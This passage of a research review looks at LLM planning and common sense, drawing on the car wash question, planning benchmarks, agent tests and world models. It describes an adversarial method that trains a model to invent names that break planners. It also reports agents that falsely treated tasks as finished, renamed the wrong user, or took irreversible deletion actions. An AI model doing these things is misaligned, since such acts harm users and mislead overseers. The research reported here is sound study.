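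*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) provides better evidence about the cause. Obadinma and Zhu trained a small language model to invent names that would make a stronger model fail. They rewarded it whenever the stronger model's plan was wrong, and also for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. A separate program checked that every renamed problem still had a solution.

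One task was to pick up a key and unlock a door. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 83% of the time with the original names and 73% with random English words, but only 14% with the specially chosen names. The same names lowered the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 93% to 16%, although the training had not involved that model.

The researchers then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out from the rules what each strange name stood for, and rewrote the problem in the words it suggested. The model recovered most of the meanings, including those of names it had failed to plan with, and then planned well on the rewritten problem. So it could understand the problem, but it had trouble interpreting the names and planning at the same time. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues had given GPT-4 a key for translating the misleading names back into ordinary ones, but it still solved only 10% of the problems, so its main weakness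 was planning.

Misleading words can also do more harm than meaningless ones. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested models on working out the position after several moves in 35 games. The models did worst when ordinary dictionary words replaced the names in the rules. Of the replacements tested, random strings gave the best results. A random string is at least distinctive, whereas a word such as "attack" brings associations that conflict with the rules. In another experiment, however, o1-preview did better with misleading names than with random strings, although the format of the problems had also changed.

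Together, these experiments suggest that much of the benefit of everyday names comes from making a formal problem easier to handle. This is different from knowing facts that the problem leaves out, such as that a car needs fuel.

### Judging a step and judging what is reachable

A planner has to keep track of each action and also judge which goals it can reach at all. For example, it may have to judge whether any sequence of connections gets a traveller to the airport before the flight leaves.

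In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether these are separate abilities, using ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some are about single steps or finished plans, such as which actions are possible now, what an action changes, or whether a given plan works. Others are about everything that could happen, such as which facts can never become true, or which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan.

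The researchers analysed the answers with a method from educational testing that estimates hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. The model with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had two abilities, which combine by multiplication:

```
chance of a correct answer =
    chance of handling the steps × chance of judging what is reachable
```

If a language model has a 90% chance of getting the first part right and a 10% chance of getting the second right, it answers correctly 9% of the time. Perfecting the first part would raise this only to 10%, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other.

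Larger models handled steps better, as did models that reasoned in writing before answering. Neither size nor written reasoning helped much with judging what is reachable. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the largest models in the study, correctly judged 93% of finished plans when it reasoned in writing. It correctly answered 57% of the questions about reachable states and only 7% of those about reachable actions.

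To find out what this model lacked, Huang and colleagues gave it a complete and correct list of what was reachable. Its score on the questions about states rose from 57% to 70%. When they asked it to write a program that would produce such a list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because the programs described or explored the problem incorrectly. The program produced a correct list for 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the final answer was right for all of them.

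This study covered only open models with at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the researchers acknowledge that larger models may differ. The flat trend therefore can't be extended to models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model's success at finding plans does not settle the question either, because a model can produce a plan by following a recipe, without the overview of what is reachable that it would need to recognise that no plan exists.

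Older and smaller models are poor at identifying problems that have no solution, even when the problems are in everyday language. Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 Blocksworld problems to make them unsolvable. With ordinary names, o1-preview identified 27% of them as impossible and gave a complete but unworkable plan for most of the rest. When random strings replaced the names, it identified 16%, and it also labelled 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

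*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) described tasks in plain English and used a hidden PDDL file to check the answers. The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. But even with plain English descriptions, the systems recognised an unsolvable task in fewer than 10% of attempts across the four models, which included the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. This weakness matters in everyday planning, because a traveller who can't reach the last flight in time would want to know before setting off.

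### What the file already contains

The obfuscation results are good evidence that planning does not require everyday knowledge once a problem is fully formalised. Classical planners have worked without such knowledge for decades, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, also planned well when most of the everyday meaning was removed from the problems.

But the tests leave out the work of formalising the problem. In Childsnack, some of the children have allergies, and any adult would know to be careful about what they eat. The planner does not need this knowledge, because the domain already encodes it as a precondition. Replacing "allergic" with a random string leaves the precondition in place, so the test can measure only how much the name adds to the rule.

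The same is true of the drive action at the start of this section, which leaves out fuel. A model given the original names might suggest filling the tank first, but random strings would give no clue that anything is missing. Yet the test would count the suggestion to refuel, though better, as a mistake, because VAL rejects any plan that contains an action the file does not list.

Putting the task in plain English does not necessarily change this. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used task descriptions that a language model had written from the PDDL files, and these stated the requirements of every action. For example, the description of a task about assigning work to computer servers stated that a server must have spare capacity before it can take on more work.

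## Do models use everyday knowledge when a task leaves it unsaid?

In February 2026, a question that leaves out its most important requirement spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), the person who posted the question had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

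### The car wash as a plan

In PDDL, the missing requirement takes one line:

```
(:action wash
  :parameters   (?c - car ?w - car-wash)
  :precondition (at ?c ?w)
  :effect       (clean ?c))
```

Walking moves only the person, so the precondition is still false when they arrive. A classical planner given this file would choose to drive. The question comes with no file and gives only a distance, which is usually enough to decide whether to walk. The model has to supply the precondition itself. This is an easy example of the qualification problem because the whole errand depends on the car being there, whereas a potato in the tailpipe is an obstacle a planner could reasonably miss.

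Opper, a company that sells software for building on AI models, put the question to 53 models and made them choose between "walk" and "drive". Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 11 correctly chose driving on the first try. When Opper repeated the question ten times, only five models were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 were never right. GPT-5 was right seven times. Grok 4.1 was right eight times when it reasoned in writing before answering and never when it didn't, but Kimi K2 Thinking, another reasoning model, was right only twice.

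Most wrong answers were sensible advice about short trips. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it means* quotes one chatbot that advised driving only "if you're already in the car and it's unsafe to walk". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

Some people also get the question wrong. At Opper's request, the data company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. The figure comes from a vendor, and some participants may have tapped a button without thinking. But the other 28.5% presumably know that a car wash needs a car, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that someone lacks that knowledge.

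Newer models still disagree. In a later Opper poll, which took one vote from each model, Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving because the car has to be at the car wash, while GPT-5.5 chose walking to save fuel.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also choose driving without reasoning about the car. On its first try, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking.

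*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by asking each question in two versions, one with the hidden requirement and one without it. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can leave the car at home. A model that always chooses driving gets the original question right and the gift card question wrong.

The researchers wrote 100 such pairs, with several kinds of hidden requirements. One pair differs only in that a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged every version. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version and the change reversed that answer. The table shows how often six of the raters and models chose the option that the requirement calls for, such as driving. A perfect score is 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

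| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |

(Some differences do not match the rounded columns exactly.)

Claude Opus 4.6 never overlooked a real requirement, but in 18% of its answers to the other versions it acted on one that was not there. All ten models in the study made this second mistake more often than the first, so a test containing only questions like the original would have made them all look better than they were. The human scores are also somewhat too high, because pairs were kept or dropped based on the same people's agreement.

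The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as the car does at a car wash. They chose correctly 73% of the time on these tasks, compared with 92% to 100% for the other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 was correct 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

To see how the distance and the requirement combine, Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open models (models that anyone can download) preferred walking at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did this for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where distance really should decide. If a model treated the car's presence as essential, the distance to the car wash would not matter. In fact, it mattered in much the same way as the distance to the coffee shop:

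```
score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

score for the car wash ≈ score for the coffee shop − a constant
```

The requirement made every model somewhat more likely to choose driving, by a roughly fixed amount. In six models, this amount was too small to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance, but only because its initial preference for walking was weak. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was 0.9. Subtracting the fixed amount, which was 2.5 for this model, gives −1.6, which favours driving.

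The models had to answer immediately in this experiment, so it measured something like their first reaction. Models that reason in writing have a chance to correct that reaction, but they still made both kinds of mistake in the main test.

### Funnels full of sand

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test called SaliTrap, with 1,145 requests that are impossible for an everyday reason. The requests contain many numbers, which make them look like arithmetic problems. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker needs to move 300 kilograms of sand over 120 metres, carrying up to 8 kilograms at a time in a funnel, and what the job costs at 8 yuan per trip. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out through the bottom of the funnel. Another user wants to pay for groceries with tokens from an amusement park, and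 a third plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise an exam mark from the day before yesterday.

To pass, a model had to point out the problem and decline to do the calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Models did worse the more numbers a request contained.

These scores cannot be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that caused failures. If a strong model detected the problem in a request, a program rewrote the request to hide the problem better, and the researchers kept versions that the model got wrong. Four of the 12 models in the final test, including the two best, were also used to select the requests. The grading was also strict, since a response failed if it pointed out the problem but still did the calculation.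 GLM-5.1 did this for 44% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.7 for 13.5%.

The way a test is built can greatly affect how well a model does. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best result on Li and colleagues' pairs, slightly ahead of the human raters, but passed only 14.4% of SaliTrap. A short question with two options makes it fairly clear that there is a choice to make, while a request for a transport schedule suggests that the user has already decided and only needs the figures.

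Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They took the cases in which four models had noticed the problem early but complied anyway, and asked the models about the fact without the request. The models rejected the impossible idea in 90% to 97% of these cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment left out requests where a model never mentioned the problem, and the knowledge is most likely to be missing in those.

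Scores also rose when Wu and colleagues gave the models a general warning to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible. GLM-5.1 went from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every request in SaliTrap contains a trap, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The test therefore cannot measure whether the warning would also make a model reject reasonable requests.

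### The same question in different wording

Jo's experiments show how much the surrounding instructions matter. In the first, Jo changed the distance in the car wash question to 100 metres and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several sets of instructions.

| Instructions to the model | Chose driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 30% |
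| Adviser, with four steps to follow | 85% |
| Adviser, with both the facts and the steps | 95% |

The facts included the locations of the user (at home) and the car (in the driveway). The steps came from a method for answering job interview questions: describe the situation, the task, the action and the result. They contained no information about cars, but they made the model state the goal before choosing an action. When given only the steps, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of its correct answers, and as getting the person there in its three wrong ones.

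After Sonnet 4.5 answered wrongly without instructions, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself 19 times out of 20. The question nearly gives away the answer, but the model probably couldn't have used the hint without knowing that the car has to be at the car wash.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the test with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short instructions and the four steps, the model chose driving in all 100 trials. Jo then placed the same steps inside the more than 60 lines of instructions for a commercial interview-coaching program. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. One response began "Short answer: Walk", then went through the four steps and correctly concluded that the car had to be there.

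Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it has reasoned. That is plausible, but the long instructions also told the model to respond as a candidate in a job interview, so the experiment does not show that answering first was the cause.

Neither experiment included a version like the gift card question, so some of the improvement could have come from a general shift towards driving. Li and colleagues tested three kinds of similar instructions on their pairs with each of four models, and only one of the 12 combinations brought a clear improvement, of four points. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first did not help it notice real requirements, and made it act on requirements that did not exist about five points more often.

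### Is the requirement somewhere inside the model?

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, examined the internal activity of two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to use this activity to distinguish questions with a hidden requirement from versions without it. On scenarios it had not been trained on, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen and 88.0% for GPT-OSS. But the strength of the signal it detected correlated only weakly with the model's answer (0.13 and 0.22).

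The researchers then tried to make the models use the information. They ran a version of each question that stated the requirement outright, copied the model's internal state at one layer, and inserted it while the model was processing the original question. In Qwen, this raised the typical odds in favour of the right answer from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In GPT-OSS, it had almost no effect. They concluded that the models represent the requirement but often fail to connect it to the decision.

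The experiment's questions came from an earlier set by some of the same researchers, in which the two versions of a question often differed in more than the requirement. When Li and colleagues audited 100 of those pairs for *The Model Says Walk*, only four met the standard they used for the newer test, and the versions differed in length by about ten words on average. The probe may partly have been detecting such differences in wording. The copied state also came from a question that stated the requirement, so the result shows only that Qwen can act on a requirement once someone has mentioned it, not that it had worked out the requirement for itself.

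Even so, these studies all suggest that in many cases the model has the relevant knowledge but does not apply it. A model that recommends walking can usually explain why a car wash needs a car, and it often does so after a single follow-up question or an instruction to state its goal. Brachman and Levesque draw a similar distinction between having everyday facts and having common sense. Giving a model more facts may therefore do little to improve its plans. When Jo supplied the location of the car, the model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials.

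### Sharing a pair of earphones

A model answering a short question has one chance to think of the unstated requirement. An agent, a language model that carries out tasks by using software over many steps, can gather information before it acts. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) used 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone to test whether agents do this.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earphone each. Besides pairing and connecting the AirPods, the agent should switch the phone to mono, because stereo sends a different channel to each ear. It should also correct the balance, which the user has set so far to the right that one listener would hear very little. Changing to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again. The user mentions none of these details, but the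 agent can discover them by checking the phone's settings and the state of the podcast app.

An agent passed a scenario only if it met every requirement. GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, passing 48.3%, followed by GPT-5 at 44.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 39.5%. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the requirements in a scenario, so it often failed because of one or two omissions. GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5%, although it is newer than GPT-5. Giving models more time to reason added at most 1.5 points.

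As with SaliTrap, the scenarios were hard partly by design. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. They also did not let the agents ask the user questions, though a human assistant might well have asked some. Some of the requirements are debatable, although two independent experts had to agree that users would expect them.

The researchers examined 156 attempts in which an agent met some of the requirements and could have discovered the rest. They found three common patterns. Agents acted without first checking things such as the calendar or current settings. They switched on the main feature but missed other settings it depended on. They also changed settings without considering whether the change should be temporary.

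An agent that doesn't look before acting, or doesn't keep a way to undo its actions, lacks knowledge of strategy at least as much as knowledge of phones. An agent that had looked first would have seen the skewed balance even if it hadn't suspected it.

### A simulated office and a real shop

*TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released in December 2024, gave agents 175 tasks in a simulated software company, such as arranging meetings and reimbursing travel expenses. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24%. The test is now mainly of historical interest, but its failures illustrate missing common sense. One agent was asked to write its answers to a file called "answer.docx" but wrote them as plain text, so Microsoft Word could not open the file. Another asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, got a name, and treated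 the task as finished without contacting that person. A third could not find the user it needed on the company's chat system, so it renamed a different user.

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real business in 2025, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. It easily found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers.

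Avoiding these mistakes required no specialist knowledge, and the model could have explained that a shop should not sell below cost. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models and better software largely eliminated the weeks in which the shop lost money. One of the most useful changes was making the model follow procedures, such as checking the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. As in Jo's experiment, requiring a step led the model to use knowledge it already had. The shop still needed supervision. After someone reported shoplifting, the model offered that person a job as a security guard at less than California's minimum wage.

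### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index measures how much paid work agents can do without such supervision. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including product animations, architectural plans, games and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and people compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

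The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Many of the agents' failures were due to poor work. In other cases, the work didn't meet expectations that few clients would think to write down, such as that a file should open or that a house should look consistent across views.

Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. The best result had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

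The index does not measure common sense separately. A project can fail because the agent animates badly or cannot use a design program, so nobody can attribute the remaining 58.7% of failures to unstated requirements. Successes are more informative because freelance clients leave many expectations unstated, and an agent whose work matches a professional's must have met most of them, whether or not it reasoned about them explicitly.

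Skill at fully specified problems is not enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The same model matched the freelancer on only about one project in five.

### Marcus and Davis's prediction

Around the beginning of 2025, Davis and Marcus predicted in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that AI agents "will not work well until major progress is made in common sense". They added that this progress might require a completely different approach to AI. They cited as support the list of failures in *TheAgentCompany*, which had just appeared.

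They also argued that developers could correct any one mistake, but that more would keep appearing because nobody had found a general solution. Language models no longer made the particular mistakes that Davis and Marcus had found in GPT-3 in 2020, but made new ones of the same kind. For example, a 2024 OpenAI model answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth.

The car wash studies fit this argument well. Claude Opus 4.6 answers the famous question correctly every time, and Sonnet 4.6 does so when given a few lines of instructions. But when Li and colleagues asked ten models an almost identical question about tyres, more of the answers were wrong than right. The best models' scores on SaliTrap and *Implicit Intelligence* also suggest that common sense was far from solved at the time of those tests.

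The prediction has been much less accurate about agents. Agents now complete two-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers achieved this with larger language models and more reinforcement learning, an approach that Marcus and Davis doubted would be enough.

They could reply that common sense has improved too, so the condition in their prediction has been met, and some evidence supports this. Without instructions, Sonnet 4.5 never got the car wash question right, while Opus 4.6, released a few months later, always did. One model also now matches human raters on a carefully controlled set of pairs. But if any improvement in agents counts as evidence of progress in common sense, no result could contradict the prediction. A fair test would measure common sense and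 agent performance separately in the same models.

The published results do not yet show whether the newest systems use everyday knowledge that a task leaves unsaid. None of the studies of everyday questions included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, and *Implicit Intelligence* tests models only up to GPT-5.2-pro. Fable 5.2 may do far better on these tests than earlier models, or it may have become much better at freelance work while still overlooking unstated requirements such as the car.

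Whether models use everyday knowledge matters most when nobody checks the result. A freelance client can reject a file that does not open, and the person at the car wash can walk home and fetch the car. But the catastrophic-risk scenarios in *Implicit Intelligence* involve irreversible actions, such as deleting old documents to free up space when some have no backup. GPT-5.2-pro passed 48.2% of these scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in that category, passed half.

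## Can a simulator learned from video replace common sense?

Language models get most of their everyday knowledge from text, which rarely describes exactly how things look and move, but video records both. AI companies have trained simulators on enormous video collections without programmers having to write down the laws of motion. If such a simulator covered everyday life, a planner could use it to test plans for errands. However, the journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued that making a simulator faithful enough requires the same data and knowledge it was supposed to replace.

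### Winning the real game

Lee's essay for Understanding AI, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, answers a reader, Isaac King. King thought that the real world, like chess, follows simple rules (the laws of physics) but has far more moves, so an AI could practise in a simulated world the way AlphaZero practised chess.

Lee agreed up to a point. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the hand could then solve a real one, with some caveats. But unlike chess, where a game won on a computer is a real game, driving a simulated car is a different problem from driving a real one, and probably an easier one.

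Closing that gap takes facts about the real world. To simulate a police officer directing traffic, a program would need to reproduce the officer's brain as well as the body. To simulate an invasion of Taiwan, China would need to know what weapons Taiwan has hidden, how soldiers feel and what American voters would support. It cannot stage practice invasions to learn these things.

Lee's last example is a rocket launch, which takes thousands of steps. A single mistake can destroy the rocket. Fuel may slosh in the tank and push it off course, or someone may leave a step off the checklist. Engineers who know enough to include such a mistake in the simulator probably already know how to avoid it.

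The rocket argument is slightly too strong. A simulator can reveal a failure that its makers did not foresee if the failure follows from laws they included. In the *SIMPACT* experiments, the physics engine showed a carton toppling although nobody had written a rule about cartons. An accurate model of liquids would likewise show the fuel sloshing, but it would not reveal that a line was missing from a checklist.

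Lee was also arguing against a stronger claim, that practice in simulators will take AI far beyond human ability. An errand planner only has to plan errands about as well as an ordinary adult, so a less accurate simulator might be enough.

### What happened to Waymo

Lee's main evidence came from the robotaxi company Waymo. By 2021, its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When Lee wrote, the cars still had trouble following directions from police officers and did not carry passengers on freeways.

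Waymo has since expanded to 13 areas of the United States, and its data show 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Simulation may have helped, but Waymo's real-world driving also grew about tenfold, to nearly 200 million miles.

The cars started carrying passengers on freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo recalled them earlier in 2026 for entering construction zones. The company resumed freeway rides in the summer, then stopped them again in November after California banned its cars from state freeways.

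A real crash has also involved a situation like Lee's example of the police officer. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo updated its software after a collision in which an officer was briefly hidden from the car. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the car stopped when the officer signalled, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove on and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

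The car could have avoided this without simulating the officer's brain. It interpreted the signal correctly but lacked the assumption that an order to stop remains in force until the officer withdraws it, even when a truck is in the way. This is the same kind of default that logicians needed for the frame problem, applied to an instruction instead of a parked car.

In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were zigzagging slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic, which Californians call a traffic break. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes slowing down at a first traffic break without knowing what it was, because police swerving across the road with their lights on probably don't want to be passed. Hogan's general knowledge of the police was enough to handle an unfamiliar manoeuvre.

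A third problem involved school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that the software could conclude that the car was in the bus's way and should move on. Drivers should usually keep out of a bus's way, but a school bus flashing its red lights has stopped so that children can get on or off.

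### How a learned world model works

Lee assumed that people would build the simulator. A learned world model instead picks up its laws from recordings, as MuZero picked up a model of chess from games. It has two main parts:

```
current state = encode(camera picture)
next state    = predict(current state, action)
```

Each state is an array of numbers, like MuZero's hidden state. Feeding each prediction back into the predictor gives the expected result of a whole sequence of actions. A planner can then search for a good sequence, or a controller can learn by trial and error using the predicted states.

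Recordings are easy to train on because each one already contains the correct answer, which is what happened next. But ordinary video lacks data about actions. A clip of someone opening a jar, for example, does not include the forces their hands apply. Developers can therefore train the network in two stages. It first learns how things look and move from a lot of ordinary video, then learns what particular actions do from a much smaller set of recordings that include action data.

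### A robot arm that works towards a picture

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a robot arm at Meta. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the encoding of the hidden parts. Because the network predicted encodings rather than pixels, it could ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's recorded movements.

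A person gives the robot its goal as a photograph. The planner encodes the photograph and the current camera picture, draws 800 random movements, and predicts the result of each. It scores a movement by how far the predicted array is from the goal array, adding up the differences:

```
cost = |predicted₁ − goal₁| + |predicted₂ − goal₂| + ...
```

Suppose the arrays had only two numbers and the goal was (5, 2). A movement that leads to (4, 2) misses the goal by a total of 1, while one that leads to (5, 5) misses it by 3, so the first is better. The real arrays have 360,448 numbers. The planner samples new movements close to the best ones, repeats this for ten rounds, carries out the best movement it found, takes another picture and starts again. Choosing each movement takes 16 seconds.

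Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a controller that imitates recorded robot movements without predicting their results. The table gives average success rates from ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
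| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

They also used Cosmos, a model that generates full video and was trained on 20 million hours of footage, to plan the robot's movements. In the one laboratory where they compared the two models, Cosmos never succeeded at picking up and placing an object, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Part of Cosmos's disadvantage was a lack of computing time, because generating video is slow and it needed four minutes per movement even when trying only a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2.

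The pick-and-place results need a qualification because the researchers had already broken the task into steps. They gave the robot three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and the planner only worked out the movements within each step. Assran and colleagues say longer plans are hard because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The final photograph alone is also a poor guide at the start, since reaching for a cup does little to make the scene look like one where the cup has been moved.

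### Learning Minecraft without playing it

Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system, practises inside its predictions instead of searching them. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and making tools. The recordings included every mouse and keyboard action. Dreamer 4 never played the actual game during training.

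The researchers then had it play the real game 1,000 times, for an hour each, in random worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of the games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and got a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced people take about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to get a diamond. A controller built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model, and trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

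Learning such a long task from recordings alone is impressive. But during the test, the researchers also gave the agent a fixed sequence of subtasks leading to diamonds, so people supplied the outline of the plan, as they did with the robot arm.

To test the simulator, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside the predicted video, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They could complete 14 in Dreamer 4, compared with five in the best earlier model tested. The earlier model tended to fill the scene with large structures after the player placed a few blocks. However, Dreamer 4 kept track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed into other things.

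Another experiment tested whether a model that had learned what the controls do in one place could apply this in places it had only watched. Minecraft has an ordinary landscape and two strange ones, the Nether and the End. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video of all three but included the players' actions only for the ordinary landscape. In the other two, the model still gained 76% to 80% of the accuracy that the missing action records would have added. But when the researchers left the Nether out of the videos, the model predicted it badly. A simulator for errands would presumably need footage of most of the things that errands involve.

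### Floods and elephants on request

Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, has a much wider range. It turns a written description into a moving scene that a user can explore in real time (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). The scene stays mostly consistent for several minutes, and the model can remember things that have been out of view for up to a minute. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had SIMA, an AI agent for virtual worlds, pursue goals in these scenes, but gave no success rate.

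Waymo (2026) has adapted Genie 3 to simulate driving. The company points out that a simulator trained only on its own cars' recordings can learn only from what those cars have encountered. Genie 3 had already trained on a huge variety of video, and Waymo trained it further to produce the output of its cars' lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Engineers can now ask it to simulate a tornado or an elephant in the road, or replay a real drive to see what would have happened if the car had not yielded.

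This answers part of Lee's argument, since Waymo did not have to send cars into tornadoes. The simulator still depended on real-world data, but that data included video other people had already filmed. Its accuracy is harder to check for rare scenes, because Waymo has millions of miles of recordings to compare with an ordinary simulated street but few or no drives past elephants. Waymo did not report in its announcement how much the new simulator improved the cars' driving.

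In February 2026, Waymo showed a scene of a flooded suburban street with furniture floating past. On April 20, an empty Waymo failed to stop at a flooded stretch of a real road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads, the cars might slow down but not stop after detecting water that was possibly too deep to cross.

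Waymo has not reported whether it trained the cars on simulated floods, so we can't judge the simulator by this incident. But according to the recall report, the cars detected the water and still made the wrong decision. A simulator can show a flood realistically without indicating that arriving late is better than driving into the water. Someone has to build that preference into the score used to train the car.

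Lee's point about unforeseen failures still applies. An engineer who has never heard of a traffic break will not ask the simulator for one. Waymo can reduce this problem by turning ordinary dashcam footage into simulations, which lets it use events that nobody at the company thought of, as long as somebody filmed them.

### Can models plan from what they see?

Generated video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. In early 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues introduced Physics-IQ, which compares a model's continuation of a filmed physical event with what happened. They found that Sora and other video models of the time had a very limited understanding of physics, and that more realistic-looking output did not indicate a better understanding. Those models are old now, but how realistic a simulator's video looks still doesn't tell a planner whether its predictions are accurate.

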